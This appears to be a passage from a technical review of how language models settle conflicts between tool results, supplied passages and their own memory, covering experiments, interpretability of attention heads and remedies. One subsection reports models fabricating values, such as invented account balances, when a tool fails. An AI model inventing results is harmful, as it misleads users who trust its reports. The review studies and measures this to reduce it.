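Varlamov and colleagues tested this by changing only the heading above the same content. One heading presented the content as the result of a tool call by the model, and the other as a snippet retrieved from a document search. With the snippet heading, the rate of repeating wrong values was 35 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models showed no clear change. Llama's acceptance of correct values also fell by 12 points, so it had become more distrustful of right and wrong values alike. Qwen's acceptance of correct values fell by 25 points, less than the drop for wrong values, which suggests some ability to tell them apart.

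Yang and colleagues put the same kind of false content in a tool result, in a user's message, or under a heading marked as context. Six models adopted false search results 75.4% of the time from the tool, 77.4% from the user and 82.7% from the context passage. For arithmetic, the models adopted wrong numbers far more often from code they had run (40.2%) than from the user (1.8%) or the context passage (3.8%).

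The two studies' results for searches therefore conflict, since the passage format made models rely less on the results in one study and more in the other. Varlamov and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed so little, but it covers only small, older models. In Yang and colleagues' tool condition, models wrote their own queries and could call the tool repeatedly, so the two conditions differed in more than the label. Neither result supports a general rule that models rely more on tools than on passages. But the arithmetic result shows that tests with passages can badly underestimate how much a model will rely on a program's output.

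### When to follow the tool and when to ignore it

As with documents, following a tool raises accuracy when the tool is right more often than the model's memory. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of six models, with unaltered information, search raised accuracy from about 53% to 94%, and the code tool raised it from about 86% to nearly 100%. When a task needed both a looked-up fact and a calculation, accuracy was about 98% with correct results and 20% to 26% when both results were corrupted.

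The best policy depends on both memory and tools. Suppose the travel assistant gets 500 questions about exchange rates and 500 sums, such as the total cost of a trip. It gets 10% of the rates and 95% of the sums right from memory. Its tools are equally reliable for both kinds of question. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 1,000.

| Policy | Tools right 90% of the time | Tools right 60% of the time |
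|---|---|---|
| Always use memory | 525 | 525 |
| Always follow the tools | 900 | 600 |
| Tools for rates, memory for sums | 925 | 775 |

Always following the tools gives 25 fewer correct answers than the mixed policy when the tools are good, and 175 fewer when they are poor. A developer whose tools are nearly always right therefore has little to gain from making a model more sceptical of them, and could easily lose accuracy if the model starts to reject correct exchange rates too.

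We can use the same numbers to decide whether the assistant should answer when a tool returns nothing. On Pham Van and Tran's scale, declining scores 0. Giving a rate from memory scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the assistant should decline. Doing the sum without the tool scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, so it should answer. An assistant that always declined or always answered when a tool failed would get one of these cases wrong.

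A high override rate doesn't always mean a model should have trusted itself. Yang and colleagues report their highest rate, 91.9%, for multiple-choice questions about long documents that a sub-agent had read and the model had not. Without the sub-agent's report, the models got 40.3% right, where random choice among four answers would give 25%. Some of the correct answers that the models gave up for false reports were therefore lucky guesses. With accurate reports, the models got 99.2% right, so following the sub-agent was a good policy that failed when the researchers corrupted the reports.

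The opposite error is to ignore a tool that is right. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. In each task, a simulated tool returns a value that counts as correct but differs from one that a model is likely to remember. All but two of the models, both versions of Llama 3.1, called the tool and then disregarded its result in fewer than 6% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30.4%, although in *MemToC* it followed correct results 93.1% of the time. The measures differ, because Soni counts a result as disregarded whenever the answer doesn't use the returned value, even if the model didn't replace it with a remembered one.

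For 18 of the 19 models, failing to make a valid tool call was more common than ignoring the result. These models failed to produce a valid call in between 11.8% and 28.5% of the tasks, even though the tool was available and the task required it.

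## How the conflict is settled inside the network

Most of the experiments so far judged a model only by what it wrote. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers inside the network as it answers and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. They have mostly used questions about capital cities, with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of France is Rome.

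### The parts of the network

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in its prompt and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model used in many of these studies, has 48. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and a *feed-forward block*, which works on one token at a time and adds associations stored in its weights. For example, an attention head can add some of the information in the list for "France" to the list for the question's last token, and a feed-forward block can add information about Paris to the list for "France".

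Each layer adds its results to the list it received. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this as

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ,

where x_ℓ is a token's list after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the attention heads add and m_ℓ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every word it could write next, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

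p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v),

where s_w is the score of word w and the sum runs over all words v. Suppose Paris scores 12, Rome scores 11 and nothing else comes close. Paris then has a probability of 73% and Rome 27%. Adding 2 to Rome's score reverses the two figures. Parts in many layers contribute to both scores, so a small change in one of them can decide a close contest.

### Switching off, scaling and replacing

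To find out what a part does, researchers interfere with it. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, multiply a part's output by a number α and measure the change in the probability of an answer y:

P(y | output × α) − P(y).

Setting α to 0 switches the part off. If Paris then becomes less likely, the part was helping to produce Paris, either directly or by supplying something that later parts used. A value above 1 strengthens the part's contribution, and a negative value reverses it.

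Researchers can also replace a part's activity, which is called *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, such as one that gives Rome as the capital and one that names no city, and copy the part's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the part passes on information that differs between the prompts. Switching a part off can give later layers input unlike any they received in training, so the answer may change only because the network is damaged. Replacement carries less of this risk because the new output comes from a real run, but it needs a second prompt that closely matches the first.

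### From "France" to Paris or Rome

Jin and colleagues traced the question about capitals through two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Switching off feed-forward blocks in the early layers had a large effect on the probability of the answer, while switching them off in the late layers had little or no effect. This is probably because the early blocks add the model's stored information about each word to that word's own list.

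Blocking attention from the last token to one part of the prompt at a time showed the order in which that token collects information. It first collects what the question asks for, a capital, and then the country. In the middle and late layers it collects possible answers. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less likely. The remembered answer therefore comes partly from the false sentence, because naming France there gives the model another place from which to recall Paris.

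When the prompt also contained a sentence with the correct capital, GPT-2 XL gave that capital 97.6% of the time. It seems to have copied the name from the sentence instead of using the country to recall it. This may help explain why a single supporting passage made such a difference in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave the first detailed account in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, where they attributed the remembered answer and the prompt's answer to different attention heads. They examined the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, and calculated how much each added to the score of the remembered capital compared with the capital in the prompt. They called a head that favoured the remembered capital a *memory head* and one that favoured the capital in the prompt an *in-context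 head*, which later papers shorten to *context head*.

Scaling the output of one memory head greatly changed how often the model followed the prompt. Across 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals, the model originally gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the remembered one 43%. When the researchers multiplied the head's output by −0.7, the figures became 86.2% and 4%. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

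A negative multiplier makes the head push against the remembered city, which it doesn't normally do. The test therefore shows that this head can change the answer, but not how much it usually contributes. The head also seems more specialized for geography than for memory in general. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and the same scaling failed on facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a processor, where it made both remembered answers and answers from the prompt less common.

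An attention head can store associations as well as fetch those that a feed-forward block has supplied. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that bring a country's name to the last token. Only one of them can turn a country into its capital using its own weights. The other is active in many tasks, including some that depend only on the prompt.

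Jin and colleagues found both kinds of head in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL. They proposed that the two "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity during knowledge conflicts". If so, the conflict arises where the two groups' outputs are combined, and removing one group leaves the other to determine the answer.

### Heads that change role

Li and colleagues tested whether a head keeps its role when the form of the conflict changes. They asked Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, to name capitals. It answered correctly 94.1% of the time when asked a plain question, 15.1% after a one-sentence contradiction, and 1.1% after a fluent passage supporting a false capital. They then switched off individual heads and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the false capital after the one-sentence contradiction. The table shows the change in probability for the top four.

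| Head switched off | One sentence: prompt's answer | One sentence: remembered answer | Passage: prompt's answer | Passage: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With the one-sentence contradiction, all four are memory heads, because switching them off makes the remembered answer less likely. (The preprint mistakenly calls them context heads, and the published version by Li and colleagues corrects this.) With the fluent passage, the last two support the passage's answer instead. Switching off head 3 in layer 9 made the false capital less likely and the true one more likely.

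The researchers also switched off larger parts of the model. Switching off a whole layer never made the remembered answer more likely under all three prompts, whichever of the 26 layers they chose. Switching off only the feed-forward block did so in one layer, and switching off only the attention heads did so in six. Switching off almost any part made the remembered answer less likely on the plain question and more likely with the passage.

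This broad reversal is weaker evidence than the table. A model that is right 94.1% of the time has little room to improve, and one that is right 1.1% of the time has little room to get worse, so general damage to the network could produce the same pattern. Such damage less easily explains why removing two heads made the false capital more likely while removing two others made it less likely with the same passage. Still, these are only four heads in one small model, tested on one kind of fact.

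Removing three heads at once worked better than removing ten. With the passage present, the probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the most effective single head, and to 0.24 when they removed the top three. It reached only 0.14 when they removed the top ten, although removing any one of the ten alone had raised the probability.

A toy network with two layers and one head in each offers an explanation. It learns to recall the answer that belongs to a subject, and also to repeat whatever word followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. The head in the first layer records which word came before each word. The head in the second layer uses that record to find the word to repeat, but it also recalls the answers that belong to subjects. When a prompt calls for both tasks, the network gives the remembered answer if

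exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄.

Here C₁ measures how strongly the second head attends to the word it could repeat, and C₂ measures how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ measures how strongly the head then promotes the repeated word, and C₄ how strongly it promotes the remembered answer. If C₃ and C₄ are equal and C₁ is one more than C₂, the left side is about 2.7 times the right. Li and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, ordinary training on both tasks produces this dual-purpose head.

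The toy network also shows that two removals that each help alone can fail when combined. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to repeat, so it supplies the remembered fact instead. If a researcher had already classed the second head as a context head and removed it too, the network would lose the remembered answer.

### Feed-forward blocks and answers that contradict the text

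Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, looked for the influence of memory in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 8B. A block's output is a weighted sum of stored lists of numbers,

m = Σ a_j · v_j,

where v_j is one of the stored lists and a_j depends on how well the current token matches the pattern that goes with it. The researchers count v_j as active when a_j is above zero, and they measured the share of active lists in each layer. In layers 20 to 29, this share was higher for answers that contradicted an accurate passage than for answers that agreed with it. In most other layers the two groups barely differed.

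The method of collecting answers complicates the comparison. The researchers asked each question several times closed-book, kept an answer if the model gave it in at least half of the attempts, and then sorted the answers by whether they contradicted the passage. Both groups of answers therefore came from memory, so the extra activity may reflect recalling something false rather than ignoring a text.

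Suppressing the most active of these blocks made the contradicting answers less likely, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the blocks help cause them. But suppression also made correct answers less likely, as measured by perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text less probable. Without the passage, the perplexity of the correct answer rose from 28.4 to 261.9, about ninefold. With the passage, it rose from 7.4 to 46.9, about sixfold. The blocks seem to matter more for recall than for reading, but the model needs them for both.

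Another experiment compared the effects of suppressing different parts of the model after it had been further trained to use passages. The average memorization ratio was 9.3% with no suppression, 8.3% with the chosen feed-forward blocks suppressed, 9.2% with attention heads suppressed, and 9.8% with randomly chosen feed-forward blocks suppressed. Suppressing the chosen blocks had the largest effect, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support for the claim that feed-forward blocks play the central role.

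### When memory contradicts itself

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately created intra-memory conflicts by training GPT-2 XL and three other small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed on one fact, such as which university the person attended. The researchers also trained a second version of each model on only one biography per person.

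The *logit lens* applies the model's final scoring step after each layer to show which word the model would have chosen at that point. In GPT-2 XL, both versions grew more certain at the same pace until layer 40. Over the remaining layers, the version without contradictions continued to grow more certain, while the other became less certain as a rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern.

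To test whether individual heads caused the model's answer, they took 30 that strongly supported it and replaced their outputs with those from the version without contradictions. This switched the answer to the other stored fact in 68% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was only 35% to 61% for conflicts about real people and events, built from Marjanović and colleagues' questions. Real names occur throughout a model's original training data, and fewer heads supported just one of the two answers, so a targeted change had less to act on.

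Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that settle conflicts in general. They selected heads that were among the strongest contributors in at least half the cases. Replacing those heads' outputs changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. They think it more likely that separate groups of parts of the network retrieve each fact, and that the answer depends on which group the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was fairly coarse and left feed-forward blocks largely unexamined, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

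### Agreements, disagreements and limits

These studies mostly find that the competing answers become distinct late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the capitals task. In every model family they tested, the preference for memory or context became clear only in the second half of the layers. For conflicts within memory, Pham and colleagues located the change in the last few layers. But the logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, which could be later than the step that determined it. It is also known to be less reliable in early layers.

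Jin and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks hardly mattered in GPT-2 XL, but Huang and colleagues found that they did matter in Llama 3 8B. The studies also used different methods. Jin and colleagues switched off about five neighbouring blocks for one part of the prompt at a time, and measured answers about capitals. Huang and colleagues suppressed eight blocks throughout and used questions on many subjects. Running both tests on both models would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

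Researchers also disagree about how far a head's role extends. Jin and colleagues found that the heads they had identified using prompts about capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, and concluded that the heads were universal. Li and colleagues found that such heads worked for official languages but not for company headquarters. This fits a geographical memory head, like the one in Pythia, better than a general switch between memory and context.

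A network can also contain information that has little effect on its answers. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with false claims, such as that grass is purple, presented either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed 90% of the definite claims and 14% of the rumours. The researchers identified a pattern of activity that differed between the two presentations and swapped its strength between matching prompts. They report that the swap reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B.

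Those percentages overstate the effect, because Shih and colleagues add the results of swapping in both directions, so a perfect swap would score 200%. On average, a swap closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. Swapping along random patterns did almost nothing, so the effect is real, but most of the difference must come from something else. In another test, the researchers could use a pattern learned from facts about states to tell almost perfectly how a prompt about countries had presented its claim. Swapping that pattern hardly changed the answers, although they changed only one layer at a time in this test, instead of eight.

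Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't run such tests on commercial models whose weights are private. The answers are usually a word or two long. Researchers wrote most of the conflicting texts themselves, but Huang and colleagues used real, accurate passages, which are closer to what a user would paste in to correct an outdated model. These studies don't show how a current model settles a conflict over several pages of reasoning, where it can state the remembered answer, reject it and then return to it.

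### Remembered tools

There is little evidence from inside the network about tool calls, and almost none about calls to remembered tools that the prompt doesn't offer. Yin and colleagues' classifiers could only weakly distinguish honest replies from invented tool use. Qi and colleagues checked one internal signal in their tests with renamed tools.

The most detailed study, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), examines why a model calls a tool at all. In Qwen3-8B, every tool call begins with a special marker, so the first token of a reply shows whether the model is making one. The researchers assembled 500 pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

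They recorded the activity at the last token in layer 24 for both requests in each pair, and averaged the difference over 300 pairs. On the remaining 200 pairs, adding this average difference to the activity for "discuss" requests raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it for "write" requests lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The effect was weaker in long conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting the difference stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text replies.

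Gong and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt makes the model likely to call a tool. Their full prompt contained role instructions, a list of tools and a template showing how to write a call. With all three parts, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for requests of the "discuss" type. With the template alone, a call was almost certain for both types of request. Without the template, the model almost never called a tool.

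This model thus seems to call a tool by default whenever the prompt shows the call format and contains a task, though verbs such as "discuss" suppress the call. This fits the Hugging Face user's report that gpt-oss behaved better once its prompt no longer listed the tool-call channel in requests without tools. If a developer empties the tool list but keeps the call format in the prompt, the stronger cue may remain.

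The experiment measured only whether a call began, so it can't show which tool the model would have named. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines the choice of tool by swapping the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks between requests that need different tools. In Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads in the middle of the network had the largest effects, larger than those of any feed-forward block. In a Qwen model, the strongest heads and the strongest feed-forward blocks had comparable effects. These results come from only ten pairs of tools, and they don't cover conflicts between the tool list and a remembered name.

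gpt-oss would suit a direct test, because its weights are public and Mavrin has already identified tools that it calls from memory. Researchers could record its calls to `print_tree` with the tool on the list and with no tools defined, and switch off the same heads and blocks in both cases. A part that affected the name only when the list was empty would be a good candidate for the source of the tool prior.

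## Remedies and what each one costs

The available remedies for calls to remembered tools and invented results change the prompt, the decoding method, the model's training or the harness. Researchers have not yet found a part of the network that a developer could remove to stop these errors. Most of the remedies prevent one kind of error but make another more common, so it helps to decide what the model should do instead.

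### What a good response would do

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) sets three goals for a model whose context contradicts its memory. The model should detect the conflict, identify the information in dispute, and give the answer that each source supports, so that the user can choose between them. If a document names a new chief executive and the model's memory contains the predecessor's name, a good reply gives both names and the source of each.

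The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on these goals. The model wrote about 50 words from memory on each of 9,083 subjects, and the researchers made a second version of each passage by swapping in a wrong name, date or other detail. When asked whether a passage conflicted with its memory, the model detected 14.4% of the altered ones. A four-step prompt, which had the model write what it could recall about the subject and then compare the passage sentence by sentence, raised this to 72.8%. When asked for both the answer from memory and the answer from the passage, the model got both right 3.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.9% with the best one. It was worse at saying whether the conflict affected a particular question, and the researchers' own prompt did less well on that task than an existing one.

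The four-step prompt helped the model notice more conflicts but also caused more false alarms. With it, 89.3% of the model's warnings were correct, compared with 99.9% with the plain prompt. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered passages, the model wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the unaltered ones with the four-step prompt. Conflicts are rare in the documents that real systems retrieve, so false warnings could outnumber correct ones. Among 1,000 documents of which 50 contain a conflict, the same rates would produce about 36 correct warnings and 83 false ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model and a current one should do better, but the same calculation applies to any detector of rare conflicts.

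Conflicts over tools need a different response. If a customer wants today's exchange rate and the tool list doesn't include search, the model has no second answer to report. It should say what it lacks and offer what it can still do.

### Giving the model something else to say

Sethi and colleagues tested how models respond when a tool returns nothing usable, and also compared ways of rewording the prompt. The figures for this comparison are all for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 688 requests.

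| Prompt | Dishonest replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Order to rely on the tool | 97 | 14.1% |
| No such order | 70 | 10.2% |
| Order kept, instruction to check the result added | 45 | 6.5% |
| Order replaced by an instruction to check the result | 31 | 4.5% |
| Order kept, status line added | 6 | 0.9% |

The status line, which the model must write before its answer, is either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Requiring this line improved 92 replies and made one worse compared with the original prompt.

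Removing the instruction to rely on the tool helped little, because the user was still asking for a balance and the prompt still gave the model no other way to finish the task. With the status line, the model can write "FAILED" and still comply with the prompt, whereas declining under the original prompt apparently meant disobeying it. The word also becomes part of the context for whatever the model writes next, and a model is unlikely to invent a balance right after writing that the retrieval failed.

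Sethi and colleagues conclude that the best-performing instruction works because it names a failure state, but their comparison doesn't quite isolate that effect. The instruction also lists what counts as a failure (an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text), which covers most of the faults in the test. It also makes the model commit to a status line before it answers. Testing the status line without the list, and the list without the status line, would show how much each contributes.

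The instruction also worked in other prompts. Adding it to CrewAI's standard prompt cut dishonest replies from 28.3% to 6.1% on subjects held out for the final test. The rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. A harness can also check for the line that declares a failure. When the model included this line, the rest of the reply was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left it out, it fabricated a value in almost half its replies, which is a good reason to withhold any reply without the line.

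The status line's side effects are unknown because every tool in the experiment had failed, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly and been useless. A result in *MemToC* gives some reason to worry. Varlamov and colleagues tried an instruction that also gave the model an alternative to answering, by letting it withhold its answer and report a disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B then followed correct results only 24% of the time, down from 88%. However, the two instructions apply in different situations. The status line is for results that are obviously unusable, such as `[REDACTED]` in place of a balance, while a correct result disagrees with the model's memory whenever that memory is wrong, as Llama's was most of the time.

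Varlamov and colleagues also tried two milder instructions on the same model. When warned that the tool might be unreliable, the model kept a correct memory 13 points more often, followed correct tool results 7 points less often, and declined to answer after a tool error 61 points less often. When told to assess which source was more likely right, it kept a correct memory 32 points more often, followed correct tool results 9 points less often, and declined to answer after a tool error 54 points less often.

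That trade is worthwhile only if the tool is often wrong. Suppose the model's memory is right on 30% of questions, as Llama's was with one wording, and let q be the share of tool results that are wrong. The instruction to assess the sources gains 0.30 × q × 0.32 correct answers per question and loses 0.70 × (1 − q) × 0.09. The gain exceeds the loss only if q is above about 0.40. For the warning, the threshold is about 0.56. This calculation leaves out questions on which the model's memory and the tool agree, but few developers would keep a search tool that was wrong 40% of the time.

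The effect of a prompt also depends on its exact wording. Across four models and three instructions, the models kept correct memories more often in 11 of 12 combinations, but only three of those gains held up under all three wordings of the task. Deleting a remark that the tool couldn't be called again, which has nothing to do with reliability, made Llama follow correct results 9.3 points less often.

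Remedies look less promising when tools are missing. Yin and colleagues tried to reduce the invented tool use they had measured by adding instructions to the prompt, but found only marginal gains, possibly because a missing tool leaves no faulty result in the prompt for an instruction to refer to.

### Amplifying the text

A developer with access to a model's scores can change how it picks words instead of asking it to behave differently. *Context-aware decoding*, from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice for each word, once with the document and once without. It then replaces each word's score with

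s′(w) = (1 + α) · s_with(w) − α · s_without(w).

A word whose score rises when the document is present gets a further boost, and a word that scores high with or without the document gets a penalty. When α is 0, there is no boost or penalty.

One of their examples concerns football. A document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early LLaMA model, asked how many there have been, still answers "Two". With made-up scores and α = 1, the method works like this:

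| Word | Score without the document | Score with it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

With the document, "Two" still leads by half a point, which gives it a probability of 62%. After the adjustment, "Three" leads by two points and has a probability of 88%.

If we replace "Two" with "Paris" and "Three" with "Lyon", and the document falsely names Lyon as the capital of France, the same scores turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because the formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on four models. All four already answered Lyon with ordinary decoding, and every method that amplifies the text also gave Lyon.

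In the original tests, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with swapped names and from 23.8% to 34.0% on unaltered passages. The results were much worse with later models. Jiang and colleagues found that it cut Llama 3 8B's score on the unaltered questions from 31.6% to 14.8%. The early models often ignored the passage, so amplifying its influence helped them more.

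Context-aware decoding damages correct answers in several ways because it exaggerates every difference between the two runs, including differences in when to stop. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then went on copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores. Exact-match scoring penalizes the extra copied text more than a reader would. But when Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge the answers by meaning in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, context-aware decoding still lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on trivia questions from 86.1% to 48.9%.

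### Deciding when to amplify

Jiang and colleagues show that context-aware decoding and several of its successors belong to one family,

q(w) ∝ p_without(w)^(1−τ) · p_with(w)^τ.

Setting τ to 0 gives the model's memory alone, 1 gives ordinary decoding, and context-aware decoding uses 1 + α. In the worked example, the remembered word leads by 3 points without the document and by half a point with it, so its lead at a given τ is

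3(1 − τ) + 0.5τ = 3 − 2.5τ.

The lead disappears at τ = 1.2. No fixed value of τ gets both answers right, because getting "Three" requires a higher value and keeping "Paris" requires a lower one.

Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing, therefore sets τ separately for each word. It compares the model's confidence in its top choice with and without the document. The method sets τ above 1 if the document raises that confidence and below 1 if the document lowers it. The size of the change depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

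They tested this on questions sorted by what each model already knew. When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, ordinary decoding gave the right answer in 1.0% to 5.3% of cases, depending on the model, context-aware decoding in under 1%, and the new method in 15.8% to 33.3%. When the passage was right and the memory was wrong, accuracy fell by two to four points in three models and rose from 59.5% to 75.0% in Llama 3 8B. The averages don't show a larger drop on ordinary search questions with accurate passages, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

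Such a method is limited because confidence is a poor indicator of whether an answer is true. In both worked examples, the model's confidence in its answer is 95% without the document and 62% with it. The router would shift towards memory both times, which is correct for Paris but wrong for Argentina.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding, tackles a narrower problem, the harm done when there is no conflict. A small classifier looks at how the model's attention is divided between the context and its own output, and predicts whether the two sources disagree. If it predicts no conflict, the model answers in the ordinary way. Otherwise the method amplifies the text with a strength of

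α / (1 + λŝ),

where ŝ is meant to measure how closely the model is already following the context. They set both α and λ to 1, and ŝ lies between 0 and 1, so the adjustment can at most halve the strength. The printed formula for ŝ gives the share of attention on the output, which is the reverse of what the explanation requires, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction.

The method removed most of the harm. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the trivia questions, which context-aware decoding had lowered to 48.9%, was back at 86.1%. On the researchers' own questions, Llama 2 7B scored as follows:

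| Decoding | Passage conflicts with memory | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8% | 78.1% |
| Context-aware | 72.9% | 82.0% |
| New method, without the classifier | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| New method, with the classifier | 74.8% | 87.3% |

The last figure is odd, because the score would have been 78.1% if the classifier had sent every question without a conflict to ordinary decoding, as intended. Each answer comes from one of the two paths, so a score above either path's own score means that the classifier sent many of these questions to the amplifying path, and mostly the ones that benefited. It may be detecting when the model is about to answer incorrectly more than it detects conflict.

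The method took 0.96 seconds per question, compared with 0.50 for plain context-aware decoding, and its classifier needs labelled examples. Training the classifier on one set of questions and testing it on another lowered the score by about four points. The method also never protects a correct memory from a false passage. In the conflict column, the researchers had falsified the passage and counted the false answer as correct.

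### Running the model twice

Context-aware decoding changes the scores at the end of the network, while *JuICE*, short for "Just Run Twice", changes the output of a few attention heads earlier in the network. Li and colleagues designed it after finding that the same head can promote memory with one prompt and the context with another, and that switching off several heads at once can undo the benefit of switching them off individually.

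The method first uses four example questions to pick about five attention heads that push the answer in the desired direction under every type of conflict. It then runs the model on the user's question and saves the outputs of those heads. In a second run on the same question, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a positive scale for some heads and a negative one for others. Because the outputs were saved before any changes were made, adjusting an early head doesn't affect the saved outputs of later heads.

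These are the average results for Gemma-2b on six kinds of fact, with the method set to favour memory:

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompt to use memory only | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Same idea as JuICE, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

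The method can also be set to favour the context, which raised Gemma's average on five sets of tasks from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 51.1% for context-aware decoding. Pham and colleagues later tried it on conflicts within a model's memory, where it needed only a few heads. Replacing head outputs with those from another run sometimes took more heads to reach the same result and did less well on facts about real people and events.

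JuICE barely reduces accuracy on plain questions, but a developer has to choose whether it favours the model's memory or the prompt. Favouring memory protects the model from a false passage, but also stops it from learning about a minister appointed this summer. Because JuICE doesn't judge which source is right, it suits a product where the same source should always take priority, such as an assistant that must follow the company's own price list.

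All these methods run the model at least twice for some or all of the text and need access to its scores or internal activity, so a developer who gets only text from a commercial model can't use them. These methods also need the prompt to contain the relevant information. If search is off and the prompt has no newer figure, amplifying the context can't produce today's exchange rate.

### Training a model to hold back

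Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* that a model that can only choose among tools has no correct option when none of them fits. Their method, Relign, adds two options. With *ChangeTools*, the model reports that the tools don't suit the task, and with *TalkToUser*, it asks for missing information. If a user asks for the weather without naming a city, the model should use *TalkToUser* instead of making one up.

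The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 10,000 example tasks. The researchers leave 4,000 unchanged, replace the tools with unsuitable ones in 3,000, and remove necessary details from the other 3,000, where the right response is one of the new actions. In the second stage, they sample several attempts at each step, and GPT-4o sorts them into correct calls, new actions and hallucinated calls. The model then trains on pairs of these attempts using direct preference optimization (DPO), learning to prefer correct calls to new actions, and new actions to hallucinated calls.

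They tested the result on 958 tasks, nearly two-thirds of which lacked either a suitable tool or a necessary detail. Their count of hallucinated calls is broad and includes repeated calls, badly formatted ones and made-up arguments. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Training | Hallucinated calls | Tasks passed without a hallucinated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool examples | 50.8% | 65.3% |
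| Preferences only | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Examples with the new actions | 23.4% | 69.6% |
| Relign (examples, then preferences) | 14.6% | 77.2% |

Preference training alone did little, probably because the judge has no questions to prefer if the model never produces questions for the user. As with the status line, most of the improvement came once the model had another action available. Increasing the number of standard training examples from 1,000 to 5,000 improved task success but left the rate of hallucinated calls flat or slightly higher.

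GPT-4o sorted the training attempts and judged the final test, so some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4o's judgments. A separate test on unfamiliar programming tools suggests that the improvement is real but smaller. When the right Hugging Face tool was supplied, hallucinations fell from 9.3% to 6.5% and correct calls rose from 87.8% to 89.5%.

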